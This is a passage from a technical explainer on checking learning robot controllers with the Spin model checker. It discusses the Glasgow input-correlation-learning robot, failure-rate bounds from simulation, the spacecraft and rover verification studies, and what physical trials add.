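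A repair that only removes runs from the model can't make a passing LTL property fail, since the remaining runs all satisfied it before. But it can remove the runs that made the pass informative, such as those in which the robot learns. Blocking a choice to remove runs may also deadlock the model, which creates new runs that stop early. Rechecking every property is simpler than working out which results still hold, and it takes little time for a model of this size.

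Automatic repair makes the full list of properties more important, because counterexamples help a language model satisfy whichever properties are checked. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered questions about what a device must do. Given a concrete counterexample, it corrected 97.1 percent of its initially wrong answers within five attempts, compared with 59.4 percent when given only the requirement. *PAT-Agent* lets the user specify the expected result for each property, so the example robot's list should include `untrainable` with the expected result "fails".

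Carefully revising a design after a counterexample can lead to a proof that it is correct. In *Formal verification of mobile robot protocols*, Bérard and colleagues found a counterexample in an existing protocol for mobile robots, modified the protocol and proved the new version correct.

### From a trace to a test

A counterexample can also serve as the basis for a test. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015) takes traces from another model checker, UPPAAL, and removes the robot's own actions. The simulator then reproduces the remaining events in the robot's surroundings while the real control code decides what the robot does. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) started from 91 hand-written properties for a robot that assists in manufacturing, extracted abstract tests from the resulting traces, and filled in details such as pressure and location at random to produce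 160 concrete tests.

For the example robot, the script keeps the posts and the starting position from the trace but drops the turns and weights. The tester then varies the post's sideways position, say from 2 cm left to 2 cm right, to see where the antennas begin to touch. Loading both weights as 5 instead of training the robot saves time, but a full test starts them at 0 and includes the ten training hits, because the real learning code might not produce the weights in the trace.

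In a physical test, the robot must be aimed carefully at the start. From 60 cm, it must drive within about one degree of the right heading for the post to pass between the antennas. From 20 cm, the tolerance is almost three degrees. If an antenna touches the post, the tester should measure where the post met the robot before concluding that the model was wrong, since the robot may have been off course. One clean reproduction is enough to confirm the fault. After the repair, the tester repeats the same script as a regression test whenever the robot changes.

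Tests generated from a model's traces miss behaviour that the model leaves out. In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), the model of a robot handing an object to a person assumed that both followed the handover protocol, so neither broke it in any trace. The example model treats the robot as a point, but a real robot's front is several centimetres wide. A 2 cm rod could pass between the middle antenna and an outer one, which are 3 cm apart, and hit the body beside the inner sensor. Spin can't produce a trace of that collision until the modeller gives the robot a width.

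Besides exposing faults, counterexamples can serve as driving plans, as in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025).

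## The Glasgow robot: a learning controller checked with Spin

Bernd Porr, one of the researchers behind that planning robot, had earlier helped to develop input correlation learning. He also worked with Ryan Kirwan, Alice Miller and Paolo di Prodi at the University of Glasgow on the main published attempt to check a learning robot with Spin. The work produced four publications. Miller and colleagues presented a six-page paper at a control engineering conference in Birmingham in June 2013. *Formal Modeling of Robot Behavior with Learning* (Kirwan, Miller and colleagues, 2013) is a 44-page article in the journal *Neural Computation*. Kirwan's thesis followed in 2014. *Model checking learning agent systems using Promela with embedded C code* (Kirwan, Miller and Porr, 2016) describes the two main techniques in enough detail for other engineers to reproduce them.

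The robot moves around a fixed circular environment and learns to avoid obstacles. Its learning rule is inspired by insects, which learn to do the same in response to pain signals from their antennae. Kirwan and colleagues call the system fairly simple.

A circular arena is easier to model than a rectangular room because it looks the same from every direction. Two numbers, the robot's distance from the wall and its angle to the wall, determine when it will touch the wall, while a rectangular room takes three. But a circle has no corners in which a robot could get stuck, so passing the check in a circular arena doesn't show that the robot would pass in an ordinary room.

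### The learning rule in numbers

The first section described input correlation learning in words. For a robot with one early signal and one reflex signal, the formulas are:

- v = w₀u₀ + w₁u₁
- dw₁/dt = μ · u₁ · du₀/dt

Here u₁ is the filtered signal from the long antenna and u₀ is the filtered signal from the collision sensor. The output v steers the robot. The reflex weight w₀ is fixed, w₁ is the learned weight, and μ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. A program that works in steps replaces du₀/dt with the change in u₀ since the previous step.

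Suppose μ is 0.1 and the robot brushes an obstacle with its long antenna just before hitting it. With invented signal values, the encounter might look like this:

| Step | Early signal u₁ | Reflex signal u₀ | Change in u₀ | Change in w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.040 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.015 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.012 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.004 |

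At step 2, for example, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.040. Over the whole encounter it rises by 0.039. The early signal is strong while the reflex signal is rising and weak while it is falling, so the gains outweigh the losses. If the early signal took the same values in reverse order and peaked after the hit, the weight would fall by 0.042. A constant early signal, perhaps from a jammed antenna, would cause no lasting change, because the reflex signal falls by as much as it rises.

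Older rules in the tradition of the psychologist Donald Hebb correlate an input with the output. In this notation, such a rule might be dw₁/dt = μ · u₁ · dv/dt. But v already contains w₁u₁, so the early signal is partly correlated with itself. Porr and Wörgötter point out that this can create positive feedback, in which a larger weight produces a larger output, which raises the weight again. With steps as coarse as those in the table and a weight of 0.5, the early signal alone would add about 0.03 to the weight at every touch, even if the robot never hit anything.

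Removing the output from the rule also helps Spin, because with input correlation learning the weight stays constant once the reflex signal has died away. The robot can then return to exactly the same state, which lets Spin stop searching along that path. If every touch changed the weight slightly, a robot that had learned to avoid everything would still keep reaching new states.

*Differential Hebbian learning with time-continuous signals for active noise reduction* cites earlier work showing that the rule reliably converges in closed-loop systems, so that the agent always learns to react to the earlier event. This claim covers every run, but it depends on the early signal being present. With the thin post from the previous section, which slipped between two antennas, u₁ would stay at zero throughout the collision, so the robot would learn nothing however often it hit the post.

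Convergence can also be very slow. As the weight grows, the robot turns more strongly at each touch and hits the obstacle less hard, so the next increase in the weight is smaller. If each encounter closes a tenth of the gap between the current weight and the weight the robot needs, less than 5 percent of the gap is left after 29 encounters. In exact arithmetic, though, the gap never closes, and the robot keeps touching the obstacle more and more lightly. The property `settles`, which requires hits to stop eventually, would then fail because of contacts too weak to matter. The modeller has to decide how strong a contact must be to count as a hit.

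### From a coarse grid to embedded C

The Glasgow group's early models, from 2010, were much cruder. They contained two or more identical robots learning to avoid each other and the obstacles in a walled area. The floor was a grid of 22 by 22 cells, including the wall. Each robot covered two by two cells and had two antennas four cells long, at 45 degrees, and two collision sensors one cell long. It moved one cell at a time in one of eight directions and steered by the difference between the readings from its left and right antennas.

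The group tried both Spin and PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. Promela was the richer modelling language, but PRISM could handle larger state spaces and calculate probabilities. One of the properties the group wrote for Spin was that a robot never collides with the other robot or an obstacle. For the two robots, it had roughly this form:

```promela
ltl apart { always !(x1 == x2 && y1 == y2) }
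```

This formula needs care when a robot is two cells wide. If `x1` and `y1` give the position of one particular cell of the first robot, such as its lower left one, two robots overlap in nine relative positions, and the formula forbids only one of them. A stricter version would be:

```promela
ltl no_overlap { always !((x1 - x2 < 2) && (x2 - x1 < 2) &&
                          (y1 - y2 < 2) && (y2 - y1 < 2)) }
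```

PRISM gave a surprisingly high long-run probability, 0.0064, that two robots would be in the same cell. Two points placed at random on the 400 cells inside the wall would coincide with a probability of only 0.0025. If the PRISM model used the same grid, robots that were trying to avoid each other shared a cell more than twice as often as chance would predict. The high figure may come from the model, which included a probability that the two robots would move in step. The group had no accurate way to choose this value, although it affected every result.

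The early models also assumed that the antennas behaved like perfect springs, that the robots always moved and turned with the same accuracy, and that small errors in the sensors' positions didn't matter. The modellers admitted that these assumptions made it unclear how relevant the verification was.

A grid with eight directions also hides the early stages of gradual learning. Suppose that a steering signal of 1 turns the robot by 45 degrees. After one encounter like the one in the table, the weight is 0.039, and a full early signal turns the robot by 1.8 degrees, which the grid rounds to zero. Until the weight reaches 0.5, which takes 13 such encounters, the modelled robot does not respond to its long antenna and behaves as if it had learned nothing.

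In their detailed model, Kirwan and colleagues address the loss of accuracy by using embedded C code to represent the robot's movement. C has decimal numbers and trigonometric functions, so the model can represent a turn of 1.8 degrees without rounding it to a whole number. Using embedded C means the modeller has to track the weights and the filters' memory as part of the state.

With the extra accuracy, each starting state leads to exactly one run if the robot, its antennas and the arena all behave predictably. Spin then has only the choice of starting state to explore, and each run is the same as an accurate simulation run. Spin's advantage over simulation is that it covers every starting state and recognises when a run has entered a loop.

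A circular floor with a radius of 50 cells has about 7,850 cells, which with 360 headings gives 2.8 million starting states. If each run took 10,000 steps before repeating and no two runs shared a state, Spin would have to store 28 billion states, or 2.8 TB at 100 bytes each. Shared states would reduce the total, but decimal weights make them rare. This estimate covers only one arrangement of obstacles.

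### One model for many environments

Kirwan describes agent-centric abstraction as the main contribution of the thesis. An agent is anything that senses and acts, in this case the robot. The approach resembles the robot-centred model in the section on feasibility. Kirwan used agent-centric abstraction to generate a model of the learning robot, and the 2016 article uses it to verify several environments at once.

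The method suits a learning robot because everything the robot has learned is stored in its weights. Moving it to another part of the floor doesn't change them, so the model can leave out the map without losing anything the robot has learned.

Such an abstraction is harder to construct for a robot that learns gradually than for the invented robot, which adds exactly 1 to a weight after each lesson. Suppose an abstract model records only that an obstacle is within a certain range of distances. The early signal might then be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and the reflex signal might rise by 0.4 to 0.6. With μ at 0.1, the weight would rise by between 0.028 and 0.054, and a sound model has to allow every value in that range.

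The uncertainty grows with each lesson. After ten lessons, the weight could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.54. If the robot needs a weight of 0.5 to turn away in time, the model must include both a robot that avoids the next obstacle and one that hits it. Spin may then report a spurious collision. One remedy is to store the obstacle's exact position relative to the robot. This gives exact signals and still leaves out the map, but it requires more states.

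Kirwan and colleagues use a simulation relation to prove that their abstraction is sound for the example system, a step they say researchers often omit. This proof is probably the most valuable part of the work for anyone who wants to rely on a successful Spin check.

The proof connects two models, so it can't show that the C code describes the real antennas correctly. It is also specific to this system, and at least part of it would have to be redone for a robot with a third antenna or a learning rule with another filter.

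Kirwan and colleagues say that novices can't apply model checking in most cases, and that it usually doesn't work in its standard form. Kirwan's thesis came about four years after the group's early models. The group spent some of that time inventing the abstraction, so a second robot of the same kind should take less. Even so, the work took much more effort than writing the few lines of Promela in the first section.

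### The assumption that simulation had supported

The most striking result is the refuted assumption mentioned in the previous section. In the abstract of the Birmingham paper, Miller and colleagues say only that it was "gained though vigorous simulation", but a model checker can refute only certain kinds of assumption.

The assumption may have been about every run, for example that the robot always stops colliding after enough lessons. Spin could refute this with a single counterexample. Or it may have been about what the robot can do, for example that it can reach a certain place. To refute that, Spin would have to complete its search without finding a run that reaches the place. Simulation is more likely to lead to a mistake of the first kind, because when hundreds of runs all end well, it is easy to believe that every run does. A mistake of the second kind is unlikely, because a single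 run that reaches the place shows that it can be reached, at least for the simulated robot.

The group's early steering method shows how a failure of the first kind can stay hidden. Suppose a robot steers and learns by the difference between its left and right antenna signals, and it drives straight at a round obstacle. Both long antennas give a signal of 0.5, so the difference is zero and the robot doesn't turn. The collision signals on the two sides also cancel out. If the robot simply backs off and drives forward again, it hits the obstacle again, and because u₁ is zero, it learns nothing from either hit. In a model, this endless loop violates `settles`.

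A head-on approach is not unusual on a grid, because the robot only has to be in the same column as the obstacle and facing it. In a simulator that picks starting positions as decimal numbers, an exact tie between left and right will almost never occur. A near tie might give 0.51 on the left and 0.49 on the right, and this difference of 0.02 makes each learning step about fifty times smaller than a difference of 1 would. But the robot still turns very slightly, and after backing off it may approach at a different angle and begin to learn properly. In the simulation runs, the robot would sometimes learn slowly but would always learn eventually.

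As with the loop between two posts in the previous section, a real robot would probably drift off the exact line after a few collisions. But the counterexample matters for estimating how many collisions the robot needs to learn, because an obstacle almost straight ahead could add dozens more.

How much the refutation by Miller and colleagues matters for a physical robot likewise depends on what could happen on a real floor.

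### The comparison with simulation

Before the Glasgow work, researchers had studied this kind of learning with mathematics as well as simulation. For example, *Behavioral analysis of differential hebbian learning in closed-loop systems* (2010), which Porr co-wrote, examined simulated agents through their inputs and outputs and found analytical solutions for part of the problem. These are formulas that describe how the system changes over time. Spin can check what happens when obstacles arrive in an awkward order, but it can't explain why a weight settles, as such formulas can.

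Kirwan compares the Promela models with simulation and concludes that there is a strong case for using model checking to help analyse learning systems of this type. Simulation or physical observation is still needed, because a modeller who had never watched the robot or a simulation of it would find it hard to know which properties to check. Miller and colleagues likewise present model checking as a way to enhance and inform the usual analysis.

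The comparison has a weakness, because the people who made it had also built the models, and Porr had helped to develop the learning rule. The modellers benefited from working closely with the people running the robot experiments from the start, because they could ask what a signal was supposed to do instead of guessing from the code. They also hoped that their results would influence the designs. But people who know a system well also know where it is likely to fail and can choose properties accordingly. An outside team with the same tools might have spent months on properties that all passed. A more demanding test would give one team a simulator and another team Spin, allow both the same number of working hours, and count the real faults each one found.

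The Glasgow work is also a single case, a robot with a few antennas and a one-line learning rule. The 2010 models already contained several robots that had to avoid each other, while the 2016 article returns to one robot in a fixed arena. That was probably sensible, because a second learning robot adds its own position, heading, filters and weights to the state, and each robot becomes part of the other's changing environment. However, the soundness proof therefore covers an easier problem than the one the group started with.

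The thesis compares model checking with simulation, which leaves open how well either method predicts a physical robot's behaviour. In 2010 the group described its goal as using model checking to avoid testing the real system. The closest physical evidence comes from work with the older learning rule, like the trial in the first section. Porr and Wörgötter, in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, report that the robot's weights stabilised as the theory predicted, but that robot had range finders where the Glasgow models have antennae. The result makes it plausible that a physical robot could learn in this way, but it can't confirm the details of the Promela model, such as how far an antenna bends before it gives a signal. Chandler and colleagues wrote their own checker for their later planning robot because Spin couldn't meet the real-time demands.

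## Exhaustive search compared with simulation and software testing

The Glasgow comparison involved one robot and one team. Using both methods to check whether the trained robot ever collides helps show how they differ in general.

After its repair, the example robot has a middle antenna between the two outer ones. Spin has searched the whole model and found no run that breaks `clean`. Suppose the robot also learns from scratch on 300 randomly arranged floors in a simulator with exact positions, slipping wheels and noisy antennas, and never collides after training. Neither method found a failure, but Spin's result covers every run of its model, while the simulation result covers only the runs that were tried.

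| Result | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spin completes the search and finds no violation | No run of the model has a collision after training | Whether the robot can do something the model can't |
| Spin finds a counterexample | At least one run of the model has such a collision | Whether it can happen on a real floor, and how often |
| No collision in 300 simulated runs | Collisions are probably rare in the conditions sampled | Rarer collisions, and any other conditions |
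| A collision in simulation | The simulated robot can collide | Whether the physical robot would |

Which method finds a fault first depends largely on how common the fault is. Before the repair, a 4 cm post could pass between the two antennas and hit the inner sensor. If all the sideways positions at which the post touches something are equally likely, this happens in one encounter out of five. A simulated robot would have about a 1 percent chance of avoiding this collision in 20 encounters, so a few minutes of random simulation would have exposed the fault too. Random runs would hardly ever produce the endless loop between two posts, though, and a run that did would show only a finite part of it.

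### What 300 clean runs are worth

Call one whole run, from weights of 0 to the end of the simulation, a learning history. Suppose a fraction *p* of all learning histories include a collision after training. The chance that *n* independent histories all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
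- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

For 300 clean histories, the bound is 0.99 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of all 300 being clean would be less than one in twenty. Getting the bound below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean histories. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula for robot trials.

A similar calculation works when some histories fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for assessing learned controllers, uses the failure rate at which so few failures would be just improbable enough to rule out. At 95 percent confidence, the bounds are:

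| Learning histories | Bound with no failures | Bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

A test of 300 histories has a 97 percent chance of missing a fault that affects 1 history in 10,000. Running 30,000 is often feasible, though. If each history takes 36 seconds to compute, 30,000 take twelve and a half days on one processor or three hours on a hundred.

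The tester should fix the number of histories in advance or use a sequential test, which allows stopping early. After a repair, the tester should restart the count with new floors. If the 212th history ends in a collision and the designer changes the controller, rerunning the same 300 floors gives weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the designer has fitted the controller to at least one of them.

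Simulation runs can also pass vacuously. If the robot never finishes training in 100 of the 300 histories, only the other 200 count as evidence, and the bound rises to 1.5 percent.

### Why a whole learning history counts once

Training one robot and letting it meet 30,000 posts counts as only one trial of the learning process. Suppose one history in twenty leaves the robot with weights that will make it collide later. A robot from one of the other nineteen could pass all 30,000 posts safely. That is good evidence about its particular weights, but the formula still gives a bound of 95 percent for the learning process. Ten separately trained robots with 3,000 encounters each lower the bound only to 26 percent.

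*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests automatically generated robot controllers, counts each independent round of generation and training as one trial and runs ten trials for each method and task. Even if all ten succeed, the 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from 72 to 100 percent.

A collision rate per encounter also understates the risk over many encounters. A robot that collides once in 1,000 encounters has a 39 percent chance of at least one collision in 500 encounters, if the encounters are independent. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026), which studies robots that split and merge, therefore counts a whole episode as unsafe if any one of its hundreds of decisions is unsafe.

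The bound holds only for the conditions the simulator samples. *CORE-RL*, for instance, calculates its bound from episodes run at stated noise settings. A generator of random floors might produce a tight row of chair legs once in a million floors, while a robot in a café meets one every day. Exhaustive search has its clearest advantage here because, within the model's assumptions, Spin checks every layout, however unlikely, so nobody has to guess how often each one occurs.

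Neither Spin nor simulation covers a case that the user has left out. For example, a 2 cm rod can slip between two of the robot's antennas. Spin misses this case if the model treats the robot as a point, and the simulator misses it if every simulated post is 4 cm thick.

### Timing faults in spacecraft software

The best-known comparison of Spin with testing on a working autonomous system comes from NASA's Remote Agent, which took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. It made plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults, but it didn't learn. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they used Spin in 1997 on part of its Executive, the component that carries out the plans. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about a week,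 although each search took 20 seconds at most. They found five errors, four of them caused by tasks interleaving in unexpected ways.

One of the errors was in a task that checked for new events and, if there were none, slept until the next one arrived. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the task missed it. Programmers later made the same mistake in another part of the Executive. Less than a day after the Remote Agent took over in flight, two tasks ended up waiting for each other and the Executive stopped.

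Spin had not detected this deadlock, because the faulty code was written after the first Spin study ended. It had found the same kind of error elsewhere, while more than 300 hours of system-level ground testing had never triggered the deadlock.

Those 300 hours of testing were only limited evidence against a deadlock in flight. If faults strike at a constant rate, the 3/n rule works with hours in place of runs, which gives an upper bound of about one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight would be 18 percent. This calculation also assumes that the flight resembled the tests, but Havelund and colleagues say the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

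Testing also uncovered between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months, though it covered the whole Remote Agent and took far more time than the Spin team had. The team hadn't proved that their abstraction was sound, so finding no errors in the model would have been little evidence that the code was correct. Their counterexamples were still useful because they could check each one against the Lisp code, and every error they found in the model was also in the code.

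*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, comes closer to a fair comparison. Four two-person teams each spent 16 hours on each of three versions of the software that carries out a prototype Mars rover's plans. One team used ordinary testing, one used the model checker Java PathFinder, and one used runtime analysis, which checks from a single run whether a different ordering of its steps could have caused a fault. The fourth team used static analysis, but on a different version of the code, so its results aren't comparable.

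The experimenters planted bugs that the software's developers had made in the past. Ten were usable: four deadlocks, one data race (two tasks using the same variable at once, with at least one changing it) and five errors in carrying out plans. The model-checking team found more bugs than the testing team in every category. Only the model-checking team found the most complex deadlock, which the runtime tool was not designed to detect. The testers never found the race, and they missed two bugs caused by malformed plans, even though they had tried to write awkward plans. Runtime analysis found the race in all three versions and did best on the plan errors.

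Besides the planted bugs, the teams reported 18 bugs that nobody had known about. The model-checking team found only two of these, both of which another team also found. Brat and colleagues left all 18 out of their comparison because they couldn't tell how many were duplicates. Including them might have made testing look considerably better.

The model-checking team's first abstraction let time take any value, which produced a false alarm that took hours to investigate. Early on, the team switched to a more realistic treatment of time that left out some possible behaviour. This was a sensible way to find bugs in 16 hours, but it meant that a search that found no errors proved nothing about the full program. Because the study had only eight participants, Brat and colleagues don't claim that their results generalise.

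The rover software didn't learn either. Both studies mostly show that model checking is good at finding timing faults between concurrent tasks, which testers can't trigger at will. The example robot runs as a single process, so it has no such faults. Its difficult cases come from geometry and from what it has learned, and the studies offer only indirect evidence about such cases.

### Swarms and groups of robots

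Work on robot swarms is closer to the example robot's problem, because the robots' movements determine what they sense next. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues studied robots that do not learn but follow a simple rule for keeping the swarm together. Each robot drives forward until it has too few neighbours within radio range, then turns round. When it finds the swarm again, it turns in a random direction.

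The team used NuSMV, not Spin, to check whether every robot is connected to another infinitely often. When the robots all moved at the same time, the property held in every case tried with two robots but failed with three. In one counterexample, two robots drive north together while the third drives south. The third loses contact and turns round, but it can never catch up, because all three move at the same speed.

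Earlier work had already identified this flaw. The model checker added a very small example of it, with three robots on a 5 by 5 grid. The team then set up a simulator with the details of each counterexample and saw the same kind of run every time.

The simulator could also handle larger swarms. Earlier simulations typically had 40 robots, while the largest model in Dixon and colleagues' swarm study had three. On a 5 by 5 grid, two robots moving together have up to 40,000 states, and three have up to 8 million. If each of the three robots also had two learned weights with 11 possible values per weight, the maximum would rise to about 14 trillion.

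The swarm study also shows how much a result can depend on modelling choices. When the robots in the model moved one at a time, the property failed even with two robots. The team concluded that these failures were unrealistic, because the physical robots check their connections several times during each movement and so react almost simultaneously.

*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) has a similar design. It modelled several mobile robots and ran matching code in ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. In three configurations that passed the model check, all five simulation runs also succeeded. Problems that the model checker predicted, such as collisions and congestion, also occurred when the code ran.

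Five runs without a failure are weak evidence of reliability on their own, because the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45 percent. They are more useful as a check that the model and the code agree, although the researchers developed the two to match. In an earlier thesis on the same approach, *Model-Based Development & Verification of ROS2 Robotic Applications Using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh (2023) reports that model checking confirmed design problems that simulation did not always detect.

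### Comparisons involving learned controllers

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares learned and traditional controllers, but only in simulation. It uses S-TaLiRo, a tool that steers simulation runs towards breaking a requirement. On average, the tool found violations in 26.25 of 30 attempts with traditional controllers and 18.25 of 30 with AI-driven ones.

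The paper takes this as a sign that the tool works less well on AI-driven systems. That may be right, but a controller that meets its requirement also produces no violations, so part of the gap could exist because some of the AI-driven controllers were better. Simulation can't distinguish between these explanations. A proof that a controller met its requirement would show that there were no violations of it for the tool to find in that controller.

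*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) examines whether controllers chosen by simulation can be proved safe afterwards. In 20 runs, an automatic search chose control designs by simulated performance alone, and exact checking then could not certify any design in the final groups. When the search included verification from the start, every run kept some certified designs. An uncertified design may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to certify it. But the result suggests that anyone who wants a proof should plan for it before choosing the controller.

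Statistical model checking is a compromise between exhaustive search and testing. It samples runs of a model rather than exploring all of them, checks each run against a formal property, and estimates or bounds the probability of failure. *AS2FM* (2025) applies it to ROS 2 systems and describes it as more scalable than exhaustive search and faster than ordinary testing at finding unusual failures. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses it while training neural controllers, gradually widening the range of conditions in which the controller passes. These guarantees are useful, but like the 3/n bound they allow for some failures.

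None of these studies compares exhaustive search with simulation on a robot that keeps learning as it drives. The Glasgow work remains the closest evidence on that comparison.

### What simulation does better

For example, if sensor noise can make the robot's antennas miss touches, Spin quickly finds a run in which a trained robot misses a touch and hits a post. This shows that a collision is possible, which was predictable without Spin, but the owner would rather know how often collisions happen. If an antenna misses one touch in a hundred and each miss causes a hit, a robot has a 63 percent chance of at least one hit in 100 encounters. A simulator can estimate this probability even when the misses depend on speed, angle and wear in ways that are hard to work out by hand.

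Simulation also handles continuous motion better. A long antenna might bend against a post, spring back and register a second touch, which could affect what the robot learns. A simulator can calculate the bending in very small time steps. In Promela, the modeller would have to divide the antenna's angle and speed into ranges, which multiplies the number of states. Large learned controllers increase the number of states even more. A simulator can run a network with a million changing weights by storing only the current values, while an exhaustive search would have to store every combination it had reached.

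Simulation can also compare performance, such as which of two learning rules more often trains the robot within ten hits. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per controller, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

People who watch simulation runs notice problems that nobody thought to write down. Porr and Wörgötter's robot sometimes ended up rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle. Checking a formula about collisions would not reveal this, but an observer would see it straight away and could then write a property to forbid it.

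### Whether one method can replace the other

Simulation can make proof unnecessary when the simulator has finitely many starting states and no random events, because running every start until its state repeats would amount to an exhaustive search. But even five posts on a grid have too many possible layouts to run them all, and a simulator with decimal positions has far more starting states.

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Testing can also show that failures are rare, which is sometimes enough. If the worst outcome is a scratched table leg, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 learning histories is probably fine. If the robot works near a stairwell and the manufacturer sells 100,000 of them, about ten could fall under the same bound. In the Glasgow work, model checking also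 refuted an assumption that simulation had supported, which is another reason not to rely on sampled runs alone.

Relying on a proof without simulation puts too much trust in the model. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues point out that formal verification is usually feasible only on an abstraction, while testing can use the actual code. They recommend using several methods on each part of a robot. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) likewise combines formal verification, simulation and physical experiments.

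For the example robot, simulation can test the abstraction behind the proof. After each simulated step, a short program translates the old and new positions into the abstract model's distance bands and bearings, then checks whether the model allows that move. Running 300 histories of 10,000 steps each gives 3 million checks. Suppose the model let new posts appear only in the outermost band, as the earlier faulty version did. The program would flag the first simulated post that skipped that band in one step, and the modeller would know that Spin's pass was unreliable. Even if every check succeeded, however, the abstraction could still be unsound.

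## What physical trials add

A simulator can reveal a step that the abstract model leaves out, but only if it simulates that step accurately. If the robot turns to within 5 degrees of its target in both the model and the simulator, but the real robot stops 12 degrees short on a dusty floor, neither will reveal the error. Finding it requires measuring the real robot's turns on that floor.

Roboticists call the difference between a robot's behaviour in a model or simulator and its physical behaviour the reality gap. In *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper and de Croon (2017) used an automatic search in simulation to design two controllers for three small drones that had to fly in a lopsided triangle. One controller set the rotor speeds directly, while the other requested a velocity and left an ordinary feedback controller to achieve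 it. Both worked in simulation, but only the second worked on the real drones. The first failed even though the simulator's constants came from measurements on a real drone and the researchers varied them by up to 5 percent between runs.

In a Promela model, "turn until the gyroscope reads 90 degrees" is probably a safer step to include than "run the left motor for 0.8 seconds", because feedback can correct for a slippery floor or a weak battery.

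### Turning assumptions into measurements

Suppose Spin has proved `clean` for the example robot with three antennas, so that in the model it never hits a post after training. Each of these omissions could make that result, or another proved property, false on a real floor:

| Left out of the model | How a proved property can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel slip | The robot turns too little and drives into the post it was avoiding | Largest turning error on each type of floor |
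| Sensor noise | An antenna misses a touch, or a false touch earns it credit for a later hit | Narrowest post that the antennas always detect; false touches per hour on an empty floor |
| Delays | The robot drives more than 10 cm between readings | Longest gap between readings with all its programs running |
| Wear | A soft antenna bends aside without registering a touch | The antenna test again, after several thousand touches |
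| Battery state | Timed turns fall short, or a restart resets the weights to 0 and breaks `keeps` | Turning error near the end of a charge; weights after a power cut |
| Unforeseen objects | The robot meets something its antennas can't feel, such as a shelf above them | Height, width and movement of whatever is in the room |

The measurements have to cover the worst cases. The antennas reach 15 cm ahead and the robot reads them every 10 cm, so a post just out of reach at one reading is 5 cm from the nose at the next. At 20 cm per second, that leaves 0.25 seconds before impact. If another program occasionally blocks the processor for 0.3 seconds, the robot can hit the post before it reads the touch, even if the average delay is very short.

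A delay can also stop the robot from learning. After a hit, the learning rule changes an antenna's weight only if that antenna touched something in the same step or the step before. If a worn bumper registers the hit half a second late, the touch may fall outside those two steps. The weight then stays the same and the robot may keep colliding, even though Spin has proved `settles`.

Tests of the narrowest detectable post should include positions where it barely overlaps the antennas. The antennas are 3 cm apart, so a 4 cm post midway between two of them overlaps each by only 5 mm. The model treats this as a touch, but a real antenna might slide off the post's curved edge. A test with the post directly in front of an antenna wouldn't reveal this problem.

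A robot may make larger errors than any seen in a sample. Suppose the worst of 59 turns is off by 4 degrees. By the same arithmetic as the failure-rate bound, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of turns under those conditions are worse. A robot that makes 200 turns a day could therefore exceed 4 degrees ten times a day. The modeller needs to allow a wider margin, perhaps 8 degrees, and run Spin again with the wider range.

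Unforeseen objects are the hardest to deal with because nobody can measure something they haven't thought of. The best way to find some of them is probably to run the robot in the room where it will work, with the owner's cables and shoes on the floor.

### Checking a log against the model

Physical runs can also test the model step by step, much as simulation runs can. An overhead camera records the robot's position and heading, while the robot logs its touches, hits and weights. A program then checks each recorded step against the model.

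If the robot turns 78 degrees and the model allows only 85 to 95, the log contains a step the model doesn't allow. The cause is probably wheel slip, and the modeller can widen the range of turns. If a weight jumps from 3 to 5 in one step, the cause is more likely a mistake in the learning code, which should be corrected. Until the model or the code is fixed, the properties verified in Spin can't be assumed to hold for this robot, even if the robot hit nothing during the run.

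The camera's measurements have errors too. If they can be off by 1 cm, a post near the boundary between two distance bands might be in either, so the program should accept a step if any position within that error makes it legal. Tracking can also produce larger errors. Chandler and colleagues tracked a light on their robot in video recordings and had to keep the room fairly dark, because the software could pick up other bright points. Chandler checked each track by eye and corrected it by hand. A stray reflection could appear in a log as a robot jumping across the room, so it is worth watching the video before changing the model.

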